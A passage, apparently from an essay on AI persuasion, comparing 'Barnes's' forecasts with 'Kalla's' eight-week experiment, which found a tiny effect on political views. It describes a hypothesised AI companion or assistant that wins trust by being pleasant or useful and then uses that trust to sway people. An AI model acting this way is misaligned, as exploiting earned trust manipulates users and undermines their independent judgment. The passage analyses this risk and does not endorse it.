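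Barnes's companion and assistant fall between the two senses. They would gain attention by being pleasant or useful, which doesn't require a long plan, and then use the trust they had earned. Kalla's eight-week experiment comes closest to testing this, and it had a tiny effect on political views. But it measured one opinion on economic policy, whereas Barnes's forecasts are about whom people trust. Someone can come to rely on a chatbot for advice without yet having changed their mind about economic policy.
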